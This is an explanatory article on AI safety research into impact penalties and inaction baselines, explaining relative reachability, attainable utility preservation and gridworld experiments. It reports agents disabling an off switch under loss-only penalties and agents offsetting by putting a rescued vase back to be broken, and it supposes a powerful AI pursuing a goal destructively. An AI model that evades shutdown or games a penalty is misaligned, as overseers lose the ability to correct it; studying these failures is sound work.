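# Inaction baselines in AI impact measures, delayed effects, and the meaning of shutdown

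## Impact penalties and the world they compare against

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward according to how much the agent has changed the world. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Researchers measure the change against a baseline, which is usually some version of a world in which the agent does nothing. The choice of baseline therefore determines which consequences the agent is penalized for, including those that occur long after the action, and commits the designer to a view of what it means for the agent to be switched off. Researchers worked out most of the definitions between 2016 and 2020 and tested them in gridworlds, simple simulated environments in which an agent moves around a small grid.

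*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the side-effects problem with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalize breaking it, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such side effect. Anything the designer leaves out has no value in the reward, so the robot will sacrifice any amount of it for a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues also expect such disruptions to be bad on average, since the existing state of a room partly reflects what people want.

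Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the ideal reward into a task part and an environment part, which covers how to behave in the environment whatever the task is. The task part is comparatively easy to write, since the designer built the agent for that task. The environment part has to cover everything else, and an impact penalty is a coarse substitute for it.

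### The penalty and its ingredients

The formal setting is a Markov decision process, which describes an agent and its surroundings as a sequence of steps. A state $s_t$ is a full description of the world at step $t$, including where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. The agent observes the state and takes an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, which may depend partly on chance. The reward function $r(s_t, a_t)$ gives a number for each step. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the agent looks for the policy with the largest total reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$.

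The no-op is the action of doing nothing for one step. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a DeepMind paper that supplied much of the vocabulary, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) assume that the no-op has the same effect as turning the agent off for that step. This is a minor assumption in a gridworld, where an agent that stands still and an agent that is off both just occupy a square, but it is a substantial one elsewhere. For a robot carrying a heavy box, suddenly stopping is quite a drastic action, as Amodei and colleagues had already pointed out. Lindner and colleagues note a subtler difference between an agent that does nothing from the start and an agent that nobody deployed, which is that the first can influence the environment just by being there. For example, a motionless robot can block a doorway.

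With a penalty in place, the agent receives at each step

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ is the deviation measure (the formula that turns the gap between the actual state and the baseline into a number), and $\beta$ is a weight the designer chooses.

The penalty weight $\beta$ has to be high enough to deter side effects but low enough to allow effects the task needs. Krakovna and colleagues contrast an agent that walks past a vase with one that makes an omelette. Both may break something irreversibly, but the first can avoid the vase, while the second has to break eggs. Suppose the detour around the vase loses 2 points of reward, the omelette earns 50, and each breakage has a deviation of 0.5. Any $\beta$ above 4 makes the detour worthwhile, and any $\beta$ below 100 leaves the omelette worth making. A ban on all irreversible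 acts would rule out the omelette however much reward it earned.

In practice the designer does not know that range. Lindner and colleagues warn that lowering the weight step by step can lead straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept whichever scored best on a performance measure that was hidden from the agent and recorded whether it behaved safely. This is a fair way to compare penalties in a laboratory, but a designer who had such a measure could use it as the reward.

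### Two ways to measure the gap

The obvious way to measure deviation is as a distance between descriptions of states, but the result depends too heavily on how the states are described. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a spinning fan is a constant environment under one description and a constantly changing one under another. The two measures relevant here instead compare what the agent could still do from each state.

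Krakovna and colleagues start from reachability. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a separate discount factor. At $\gamma_r = 0.9$, a state three steps away has reachability $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, and a state the agent can never get to has reachability 0. At $\gamma_r = 1$, reachability is the best available chance of ever getting there.

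The simplest penalty of this kind is $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, which measures how hard it is to reach the baseline state itself. Without discounting, any irreversible act brings the penalty to its maximum of 1, so once the agent has broken one vase, breaking ninety-nine more adds nothing. Krakovna and colleagues saw the same thing in a gridworld where a box blocked the way to the goal. Pushing the box to one side and pushing it into a corner both made the original state unreachable, so the agent took the shorter path, into the corner, whichever baseline they used.

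Their replacement is relative reachability:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

The measure averages, over every state $s$ in the set $S$, how much harder $s$ is to reach from the current state than from the baseline.

Suppose a room has one vase, whole or broken, and a robot that stands on the left or the right, which makes four states. With $\gamma_r = 1$ and a baseline where the vase is whole, the robot can reach all four, because it can still break the vase. Once the vase is broken it can reach only two, so the deviation is $2/4 = 0.5$. With two vases there are eight states, and breaking both leaves two within reach, so the deviation is $6/8 = 0.75$. The penalty grows with the damage, as it should, but it flattens quickly. The penalty for breaking $k$ vases is $1 - 2^{-k}$, so the tenth vase adds about a thousandth. Krakovna and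 colleagues suggest weighting the states in the sum, because people value some states far more than others, and weights would presumably help with the flattening too. They also acknowledge that the exact measure is infeasible for anything much bigger than a gridworld, because it needs the reachability between every pair of states.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. The designer supplies a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary reward functions, which the agent does not pursue and which serve only to measure what it could achieve. The attainable utility $V_r(s)$ is the most discounted reward the agent could collect from state $s$ if it did pursue $r$. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, the deviation is

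$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|$$

that is, how far the best achievable scores on other goals lie, on average, from what they would be in the baseline. The full method of Turner and colleagues, attainable utility preservation (AUP), applies this idea to single actions.

The approach assumes that goals overlap. Spilling paint sets back every goal that involves a clean floor, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue many goals may also protect its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has written that goal down. Turner and colleagues report that five randomly generated auxiliary functions were enough to produce careful behaviour. The result is striking, but on a small board with one movable object, a random goal is quite likely to involve the object that matters.

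### Charging for losses or for every change

Relative reachability uses $\max(\cdot, 0)$, so it penalizes only losses, while attainable utility uses an absolute value, so it penalizes gains as well. Either measure can be used with either function, and Krakovna and colleagues tested all four combinations.

The one-vase room shows how the absolute and loss-only penalties differ. Suppose the robot has two auxiliary goals and $\gamma = 0.9$. One goal gives a reward of 1 per step while the vase is whole, and the other gives 1 per step while the robot stands on the right. In the baseline, the robot is on the left and the vase is whole, so the goals have values of 10 and 9. The second value is 9 because crossing takes a step. If the robot has crossed without breaking anything, the values are 10 and 10, so the absolute penalty is $(0 + 1)/2 = 0.5$ and the loss-only penalty is 0. If the robot smashed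 the vase on the way, the values are 0 and 10, so the absolute penalty is 5.5 and the loss-only penalty is 5.

Turner and colleagues use a case about shutdown to defend penalizing an agent for getting better at something, which they admit looks perverse. Suppose that doing nothing would lead to someone switching the agent off. The agent could then achieve nothing, so each goal is worth 0 in the baseline. An agent that hides or disables the switch keeps its full value of 10. This is a gain over the baseline, so a loss-only penalty would not penalize the agent for escaping correction. An absolute penalty counts gains as well as losses, so it would be the full 10.

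Krakovna and colleagues confirmed this in a gridworld with an off switch. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had done nothing since the start, agents under the loss-only versions of both measures disabled the switch, while agents under the absolute versions left it alone. The pattern did not hold in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck in place and the episode continues, so the protection depends on how the environment represents being off. The absolute version also has the drawback of discouraging the agent from improving things. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide, which an impact penalty would discourage it from using.

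### Three baselines on one timeline

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began: $s'_t = s_0$. The initial inaction baseline, $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$, is the world as it would be now if the agent had taken only no-ops since the start or, in the older definition of Armstrong and Levinstein, if nobody had ever switched it on. The stepwise inaction baseline, $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The number in brackets marks the step at which the imagined world splits off from the real one. At step 3 the picture is this:

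```
step              0         1         2         3

agent acts        s0 -a0--> s1 -a1--> s2 -a2--> s3      current state
                  |                   |
stepwise          |                   +-no-op-> s3^(2)
                  |
initial inaction  +-no-op-> *-no-op-> *-no-op-> s3^(0)

starting state    s0 ======= held fixed ======= s0
```

Suppose the action $a_0$ breaks a vase, and a person in the room finishes a sandwich at step 2 whatever the agent does. At step 3, the starting-state baseline still contains a whole vase and a whole sandwich, so the agent is penalized for both. The initial inaction baseline contains a whole vase but no sandwich, so the agent is penalized only for the vase. That penalty recurs at every later step, which gives the agent a reason to undo its own effects (offsetting). The stepwise baseline branches off from $s_2$, where the vase is already broken,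 so the agent receives no penalty at step 3. It was penalized once, at step 1, because the vase was broken in $s_1$ but whole in $s_1^{(0)}$.

The starting state fails as a baseline because, as Turner and colleagues observe, comparing against it can penalize the agent when a clock's hands move. The agent can reduce that penalty only by stopping the clock, and Amodei and colleagues expect it to resist every other outside source of change too, including other people's actions.

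Turner and colleagues explain that each baseline also rests on an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. A designer who picks the starting state assumes that the world was already in good order when the agent arrived. One who picks initial inaction trusts the processes under way at that moment to produce good order, and one who picks stepwise inaction trusts people and other processes to keep adjusting as the agent acts. The names of the baselines vary somewhat between authors. *Low-impact agency*, a review by Naiff and Goel (2023), uses a "future inaction" baseline, in which the agent does nothing from now on. Over a single step, this is the same as stepwise inaction.

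### What happens by default

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) say that the baseline represents what happens by default, not a safe course of action or a strategy for reaching a goal. It may not be the world the designer would like to see, because bad things can happen by default. The baseline exists so that the agent is not penalized for these, since it did not cause them.

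A commenter on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a forum post by Victoria Krakovna (Vika, 2020), wondered whether an impact measure should also put a value on the baseline, so that it would penalize departing from a terrible default less than departing from a good one. Krakovna answered that specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment, which impact measures generally try to avoid. If nobody deploys the agent and someone dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

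Lindner and colleagues instead want the baseline to represent a safe policy, and they object that inaction is often unsafe. For example, an agent that does nothing while driving on a highway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues had raised a similar worry themselves. On a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash that spills the coffee in the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it.

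The default reading seems the better definition. A safe driving policy, written by an expert for one kind of road, is already a good part of a task specification, and the penalty is meant to save the designer from writing such policies for every environment. But the car example shows a weakness in the no-op. If the agent had never existed, someone else would be driving, or the car would be in a garage. The no-op instead leaves a driverless car at full speed, which is the default only in the sense that the agent has just stopped acting.

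## Comparing with a world where the agent was never switched on

A baseline frozen at the starting state penalizes an agent for clocks and sandwiches, so the natural alternative is a world that goes on changing without the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, define it as the world in which nobody ever successfully turns the AI on. They had in mind an AI far more capable than people, with a goal as plain as making paperclips or curing one patient's cancer. Given enough power, an AI could meet the first goal by turning the whole Earth over to paperclip production and the second by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body. Instead of listing everything the AI must not do, Armstrong and Levinstein leave the goal alone and subtract a penalty:

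$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here $u$ is the score on the task, $R$ measures impact, and $\mu$ is a weight with the same role as $\beta$. They cap $u$ at a level the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, so that a huge score cannot justify a huge impact.

### The signal in the wire

This scheme measures impact as a difference between probabilities. The AI compares how likely various futures are given that it was turned on with how likely they are given that it wasn't. The second set of probabilities is defined only if the AI had some chance of staying off, so Armstrong and Levinstein send the "on" signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which very occasionally blocks it. They write $X$ for the event that the signal gets through and $\neg X$ for the event that it does not.

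The designers can make the chance of a blockage as small as they like, as long as it is above zero. The probability of a future $A$ given $\neg X$ is $P(A \text{ and } \neg X)/P(\neg X)$, and making blockages a thousand times rarer divides both the numerator and the denominator by a thousand, so the ratio stays the same. The AI can therefore be almost certain to run, and the probabilities of what would happen if it were blocked are still well defined.

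Conditioning on an event differs from making it happen. Suppose the gas blocks the signal more often on hot days. Worlds where the AI stayed off are then hotter on average, and the formula counts the difference in weather as part of the AI's impact, although the AI did not cause it. A causal version would keep the weather as it was and cut the wire. Armstrong and Levinstein mention this alternative and choose ordinary conditional probability because it is simpler.

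People's reactions are harder to deal with. If the signal fails, the designers will probably check the wire and try again, so the world where the AI failed to come on will soon contain a running AI. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest adapting other techniques to make the AI disregard those later attempts, but do not work out how. They also propose sealing the AI in a box to hide whether it is running, so that people behave the same way in both worlds until the AI does something.

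### Twenty billion questions

Taken literally, the two sets of worlds do not overlap, because every complete description of a world either includes a running AI or does not, and so has probability zero on one side of the comparison. Even without this problem, small differences can have large effects. In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day, serves apricots instead of biscuits, and so tips a very close election. They do not want to count this as high impact, because many other trivial events could have done the same and nobody could have predicted it.

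Their main answer is to describe the world coarsely, by a very long list of variables. They mention the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Io (a moon of Jupiter) and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and they want millions or billions more. Worlds with the same values for every variable count as the same world. If $V_w$ is the list of values in world $w$, the penalty is

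$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

The variables have to be diverse enough that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them, and none may depend too directly on whether the AI is running. The AI's own electricity use is therefore unsuitable, but the whole country's is suitable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. Nobody has to measure the variables, since the AI estimates $R$ itself. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an AI already in control of the world could set every variable to its expected value, so the penalty has to stop the AI before it gains that control.

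Suppose the list has two variables, whether Shanghai closes up or down and whether the pressure in Dhaka is high or low, and all four combinations have probability 0.25 if the AI is off. An AI that trades in Shanghai raises the chance of an up day to 0.9. The probabilities become 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, so $R = 0.2$. If the list also includes nine more evenly balanced variables that the AI does not affect, the same manipulation spreads over 2,048 combinations, and $R$ falls to about 0.0004. As written, then, the penalty gets weaker as the list grows, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Levinstein intend. Half the sum of the differences would be 0.4 in both cases, and they do say that softer versions of the maximum could work. Their general scheme also calls for an unbounded penalty, but a difference between probabilities can never exceed 1, so only a large $\mu$ could make the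 penalty large.

Naiff and Goel restate the idea with a feature vector $\Phi(s)$, a list of numbers describing state $s$, and take the expected value of the largest gap in any single feature:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s'_t) \rVert_\infty\big]$$

One disturbed feature is now enough, however many others stay the same. But if chance events such as the weather turn out differently in the two worlds, some features will differ even when the AI has done nothing, so this version needs both worlds to share their chance events. Both formulas depend only on features of the world, so it makes no difference whether the AI acts directly or through a subagent.

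A further problem is that any coherent answer from a useful AI is strong evidence that the AI was on. Armstrong and Levinstein respond by giving the reference world an output too. If the signal fails, a simple device sends a random message, and the AI compares only worlds with the same message $O$, replacing $P(V_w \mid X)$ with $P(V_w \mid X, O)$ and likewise for $\neg X$. This leaves the message itself unrestricted, and it could still be dangerous. A more careful version compares worlds with the same announced result. The AI might recommend one of a thousand stocks, with a random pick as the fallback, and the designers announce afterwards whether that stock did best. A random pick would be the best stock one time in a thousand, so the AI has to make the world look like one where that happened.

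### From never on to always idle

Krakovna and colleagues replaced the blocked signal with something a gridworld agent can calculate, namely a run of no-ops from the start. If $I(s)$ is the state that follows $s$ when the agent does nothing, the baseline is

$$s_t^{(0)} = \underbrace{I(I(\cdots I}_{t \text{ times}}(s_0)\cdots))$$

In a world with chance events, the result is a spread of possible states instead of a single one.

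This change removes the problem with evidence, because the calculation starts from the actual $s_0$ and runs forward with a different action. Nobody has to infer what a blocked signal would reveal about the weather. But the change also requires assuming that some action amounts to doing nothing. In their later paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that "switched off" is hard to write as a policy in an environment that has no such action, and they leave the choice of baseline policy to others. For a program that produces text, Naiff and Goel suggest using an empty string.

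The two worlds also look different to the people around the agent. In the blocked-signal world the machine failed to start, and in the idle world it started but never does anything. People would probably try to have it repaired in both cases, but perhaps at different times. A gridworld has no designers in it, so the two definitions are nearly equivalent there.

The other difference is when the agent is penalized. Armstrong and Levinstein compare whole worlds, including their futures. One of their alternative measures, for example, depends on how much evidence an ideal observer with access to, say, the state of things fifty years later would need to tell whether the AI had ever run. Krakovna and colleagues penalize the agent at each step $t$, comparing the world at that step with the idle world at the same step.

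### Effects that arrive late

The baseline formula contains $s_0$ and a string of no-ops but none of the agent's own actions, so the effects of those actions never become part of the baseline. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt at step 0, and the vase falls off the end and breaks at step 3. In the baseline world, the vase is still on its shelf at step 3 and every later step. If the deviation between a whole and a broken vase is 0.5, the agent receives a penalty of $0.5\beta$ at each step from step 3 on. On a belt ten times as long, the penalty starts at step 30.

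Two things weaken this in practice. Discounting applies to penalties too, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a penalty at step 30 is weighted by only 0.04, and a small gain on the task can outweigh it. Penalties also stop when the episode (one run of the task, after which the environment resets) ends. If a vase breaks one step later, the agent receives no penalty unless the designer adds a forecast at the final state.

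The baseline also counts late effects that nobody cares about. Naiff and Goel retell Armstrong's argument, in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and that the planets' orbits will shift noticeably within a billion years. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. They add that lifting a finger can delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. The deviation measure therefore has to filter out such effects.

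### Offsetting

The agent's actions don't change the reference world, so the agent can reduce the gap only by moving the actual world back towards it. Krakovna and colleagues designed a gridworld to show how this goes wrong. A vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the reference world, so once the agent has removed it from the belt, the intact vase counts as a deviation.

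Suppose the vase breaks in the idle world at step 4 of a 20-step episode, and a whole vase again deviates from a broken one by 0.5. An agent that saves the vase and leaves it alone earns 50 but is penalized $0.5\beta$ at each of the remaining 16 steps, for a total of $50 - 8\beta$. An agent that saves the vase and then puts it back on the belt, so that it breaks two steps later than it would have done, also earns 50 but is penalized only twice, for a total of $50 - \beta$. The second agent does better for any positive $\beta$, and a larger $\beta$ widens the difference.

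The same reasoning applies outside the gridworld. If an AI cures a patient who would otherwise have died, her survival counts as a change to the world, and the penalty falls if she dies after all. Turner and colleagues give the milder example of a factory robot that builds a car and immediately takes it apart. Offsetting is sometimes desirable, as when a robot closes a door it had to open, but the penalty doesn't distinguish desirable offsetting from undesirable offsetting. Naiff and Goel point out that undoing a change becomes more dangerous the longer it has been in place. People make decisions that depend on the change, so reversing it years later can do more harm than the change itself did.

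Some of this depends on how the designer rewards the task. Krakovna, writing on the forum as Vika, suggests rewarding every state in which the task is complete, so the agent in the belt example would receive 1 for each step with the vase intact. If it breaks the vase, it loses the later rewards. With the numbers above, saving the vase permanently is the better choice as long as $\beta$ is below 2, because each step brings a reward of 1 and a penalty of $0.5\beta$. If the reward can be given only once, she proposes restarting the idle world from the current state whenever the agent earns it. The idle world then contains the saved vase, but also anything harmful that the agent had already set in motion, so she adds a forecast at each restart.

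Comparing worlds with the same announced result, which Armstrong and Levinstein proposed for another purpose, would help in a similar way. If the patient recovered by luck in the reference world, an AI that cured her has no reason to reverse the cure.

Charging less often does not remove the incentive. Naiff and Goel describe a penalty, from a 2022 paper by Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse and co-authors, that charges for the change in the gap at each step instead of its size. Writing $d_t$ for the gap at step $t$, the sum collapses:

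$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma d_{t+1} - d_t\big) = \gamma^T d_T - d_0$$

The gap at the start is zero, so the penalty comes only from the gap at the end. In the belt example at $\gamma = 0.99$, the total penalty for a saved vase is about $0.41\beta$ instead of $8\beta$, and the penalty for a broken one is still zero.

### The Sushi and Vase experiments

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested all this with small agents that used tabular Q-learning, already a simple method then. The agent keeps a table with an entry for each pair of state and action, and adjusts each entry towards the reward that tends to follow. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, making random moves less and less often over the first 9,000 and none after that. The researchers scored the last 100 episodes and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. A score of 1 meant the best behaviour and 0 meant the unsafe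 behaviour the gridworld was built to reveal.

They combined each of the three baselines with three deviation measures: unreachability (the simple penalty $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$), relative reachability and attainable utility. They computed reachability both with discounting ($\gamma_r = 0.99$) and without. They left out undiscounted attainable utility because the learning did not converge.

The Sushi gridworld tests for interference. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, who eats it at the end, and the agent has to reach a goal square. It can get there just as fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. An agent without any penalty mostly left the dish alone and scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, the agent scored 0 under relative reachability and attainable utility, because eating the sushi puts every state with a dish in it out of reach, and the agent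 could prevent that by knocking the dish off the belt. Unreachability with the same baseline did no harm, but only because the starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and didn't affect the agent's choice. Every measure came close to the best score with the initial inaction baseline, in which the person also eats the sushi, and with the stepwise baseline.

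In the conveyor-belt Vase gridworld, the results are reversed. The starting-state and stepwise baselines both did well with every measure. This was expected for the starting-state baseline, because the vase begins whole and the task is to keep it whole. Under initial inaction, most measures produced offsetting: the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward of 50 and put the vase back on the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, so here the penalty caused the damage it was meant to prevent.

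Undiscounted unreachability and the undiscounted, loss-only form of relative reachability consistently avoided offsetting. A simplified version with equal numbers of whole-vase and broken-vase states, where the agent's position does not matter, shows why. Once the vase has broken in the idle world, the broken states have reachability 1 from there and the whole states have 0. In the actual world the vase is safe, so the whole states have reachability 1. The agent can still reach the broken states by putting the vase back and waiting, which takes, say, five steps. Without discounting, the broken states also have reachability 1, so the loss is exactly 0 and there is nothing to offset. With discounting, they have reachability $0.99^5 \approx 0.95$, which leaves an average loss of about 0.025 at every step, and this adds up until the agent gets rid of it. The absolute form also counts the gain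 in reachability of the whole states, so its penalty is 0.5 even without discounting.

The escape has a price. Undiscounted, loss-only relative reachability ignores anything the agent could reverse, however long that would take. It also shares the loss-only weakness with off switches. Setting the results for the initial inaction baseline side by side shows that no measure passed all four of the gridworlds for which Krakovna and colleagues tabulated results:

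| Deviation measure | Sushi | Vase on belt | Box | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | safe | offsets | pushes box into corner | safe |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | safe | safe | pushes box into corner | safe |
| Relative reachability, discounted, loss-only | safe | offsets | safe | disables switch |
| Relative reachability, discounted, absolute | safe | offsets | safe | safe |
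| Relative reachability, undiscounted, loss-only | safe | safe | safe | disables switch |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, absolute | safe | offsets | safe | safe |
| Attainable utility, discounted, loss-only | safe | sometimes offsets | safe | disables switch |
| Attainable utility, discounted, absolute | safe | offsets | safe | safe |

Krakovna and colleagues suspect that incomplete learning caused the one mixed result, for loss-only attainable utility. Turner and colleagues also found offsetting in their own version of the belt, where agents planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model. With the initial inaction baseline, their attainable utility agent and the discounted relative reachability agent both put the vase back, so the behaviour does not come from the learning algorithm.

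In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues nevertheless returned to the initial inaction baseline and recommended it for its handling of delayed effects. They now defined interference precisely, saying that an agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy does better than the baseline policy when the task reward is removed and only the penalty remains. They proved that the initial inaction baseline creates no such incentive in deterministic environments, because an agent that does nothing matches the baseline at every step. They left stochastic environments to later work.

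The experiments on Sushi supported this. Agents that aimed to keep future tasks possible took the dish in every episode without a baseline and in none with it. When a small neural network estimated the values instead of an exact table, the rates were 0.64 per episode without the baseline and 0.05 with it. But in environments without chance events, the 2020 method creates the same incentives as discounted, loss-only relative reachability, and an agent using that measure put the vase back on the belt in 2018. The new gridworlds included a vase in the agent's path but none on a belt, so the scores do not show whether the method leads agents to offset.

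### Elapsed time and the long counterfactual

With the initial inaction baseline, the penalty depends on the time step as well as the agent's surroundings. Suppose the agent is standing next to the vase it has just rescued. At step 3, the vase in the idle world is still intact, so the undiscounted absolute penalty is 0. At step 10, that vase is broken and the penalty is 0.5, even though the agent's surroundings are the same. Vika's forum post describes this as losing the Markov property, which holds when the present state contains everything that matters for what comes next. A Q-learning table has a single entry for both situations, so it learns some blend of the two.

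A designer can restore the property by including the step number in the state. For a 20-step episode, this makes the table 20 times as large. A robot that acts once a second for a year would need about 31 million copies of every state, although a neural network would not have to store them separately.

One benefit of adding the clock is that a penalty comparing only two states becomes an ordinary reward function, because the idle world at any given step is the same whatever the agent has done. Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, concludes that an agent with such a penalty has no incentive to restrict its own later choices. The argument does not cover attainable utility or relative reachability. These depend on what the agent could achieve with its available actions, so it may gain by giving some of them up. Armstrong also doubts how much the distinction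 matters, since an agent can get nearly the same result by steering itself into a state where an action no longer has any effect.

The comparison also requires predicting what the world would be like if the agent were idle. The 2018 agents had a perfect model of what follows a no-op. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had agents learn this from the no-ops they took, and assume that nothing changes in states where they had never tried one. The results were similar, but the assumption is unlikely to do much harm on a small grid with one moving dish. Errors build up over a long forecast. If a model predicts each idle step correctly 99% of the time, and one mistake spoils everything after it, the whole forecast is right with probability 0.37 after 100 steps and almost never after 1,000.

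The idle world also becomes more complicated over time. A household whose robot has done nothing for a year will have replaced it or hired a cleaner, so the agent would have to predict how people respond to its idleness. Nobody can check that prediction, because that year never happened. Armstrong and Levinstein raise a related worry about their own scheme, in which the AI computes the penalty $R$ with its own probability estimates. An AI that modifies itself might change those estimates, which would change the penalty.

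Vika proposes two ways to shorten the calculation and avoid tracking time. One is to draw a single state at random from the idle world's timeline and use it as the baseline throughout. This takes little computation, but if the state comes from before the person ate the sushi, the dish is still there in the baseline, and the agent again has a reason to save it. The other is to apply the penalty once, at the start, by running the agent's whole policy and the idle policy for a chosen number of steps and comparing the final states. This requires a model of everything the agent might do, whereas the step-by-step version needs only a model of what happens when it does nothing.

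## Comparing with one step of doing nothing, and why earlier effects go uncharged

Nobody can check a forecast of a year in which the agent did nothing, but a forecast of one idle step is much easier to get right because the agent can take a no-op and observe what follows. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), introduced by Turner and colleagues, needs only this short forecast because it compares the agent's action at every step with a no-op in the same state. The penalty depends only on the current state and action, so the agent doesn't need to track time. But the current state already includes the effects of the agent's earlier actions, so the penalty doesn't count them.

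### The AUP formula

The formula uses Q-values. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent would collect under the reward function $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on did whatever was best for $R_i$. For a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary reward functions, and with $\varnothing$ standing for the no-op, the penalty is

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{R}|}\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

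The agent does not receive this number directly. Turner and colleagues first divide it by

$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{R}|}Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

which is everything the agent could achieve on the auxiliary functions after one step of doing nothing. They then multiply by a weight $\lambda$, which has the same role as $\beta$ in the general formula:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}$$

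In the earlier room with one vase, the robot stands on the left and $\gamma = 0.9$. One auxiliary function gives 1 for each step while the vase is whole, and the other gives 1 for each step while the robot is on the right. If the robot does nothing for a step, the two Q-values are 10 and 8.1, and their sum, 18.1, is the scale. If it smashes the vase instead, they are 1 and 8.1, so the penalty before scaling is 9. With $\lambda = 0.67$, Turner and colleagues' default, the scaled penalty for smashing the vase is $0.67 \times 9/18.1 \approx 0.33$. Walking to the right raises the second Q-value to 9, which gives a scaled penalty of about 0.03.

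The penalty is divided by a scale because the size of a Q-value is arbitrary. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by 100 multiplies both the penalty and the scale by 100, so their ratio stays the same. Adding a constant to every reward, however, changes the ratio. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.996$, adding 1 to every reward adds 250 to every Q-value. The differences between Q-values stay the same, but the scale at least doubles, so the scaled penalty for the same act is at most half as large. Turner and colleagues' proof that neither kind of change matters applies to another scale they allow, the penalty of some mild action that the designer picks.

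Scaling also makes $\lambda$ easier to interpret. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, so every auxiliary function is then worth 0 and the penalty equals the scale. The reward of 1 for reaching the goal becomes $1 - \lambda$, so the agent keeps a third of it when $\lambda$ is 0.67 and never finishes the task when $\lambda$ is above 1. They suggest reading $\lambda$ loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be.

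An agent can learn the auxiliary Q-values without a model of the world, because $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$ is another entry in its table. Turner and colleagues used 30 random auxiliary functions by default. Their agent learned the auxiliary Q-values alongside the task, and they prove that this process converges. The discount factor $\gamma$ mattered a good deal. When it is low, the auxiliary values depend mostly on what is next to the agent, so even walking incurs a large penalty. In the gridworld with a crate, 0.996 worked best, and values closer to 1 did worse because the agent needed more experience to learn the Q-values.

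### Why doing nothing is free

If $a$ is the no-op, the two terms in each difference are identical, so the penalty is 0 in every state, even when the agent has just lit a fuse.

Turner and colleagues wanted this property. Under the other two baselines, an idle agent can still be penalized, which gives it a reason to interfere or offset. An AUP agent can always avoid a penalty by doing nothing, so it doesn't have that reason.

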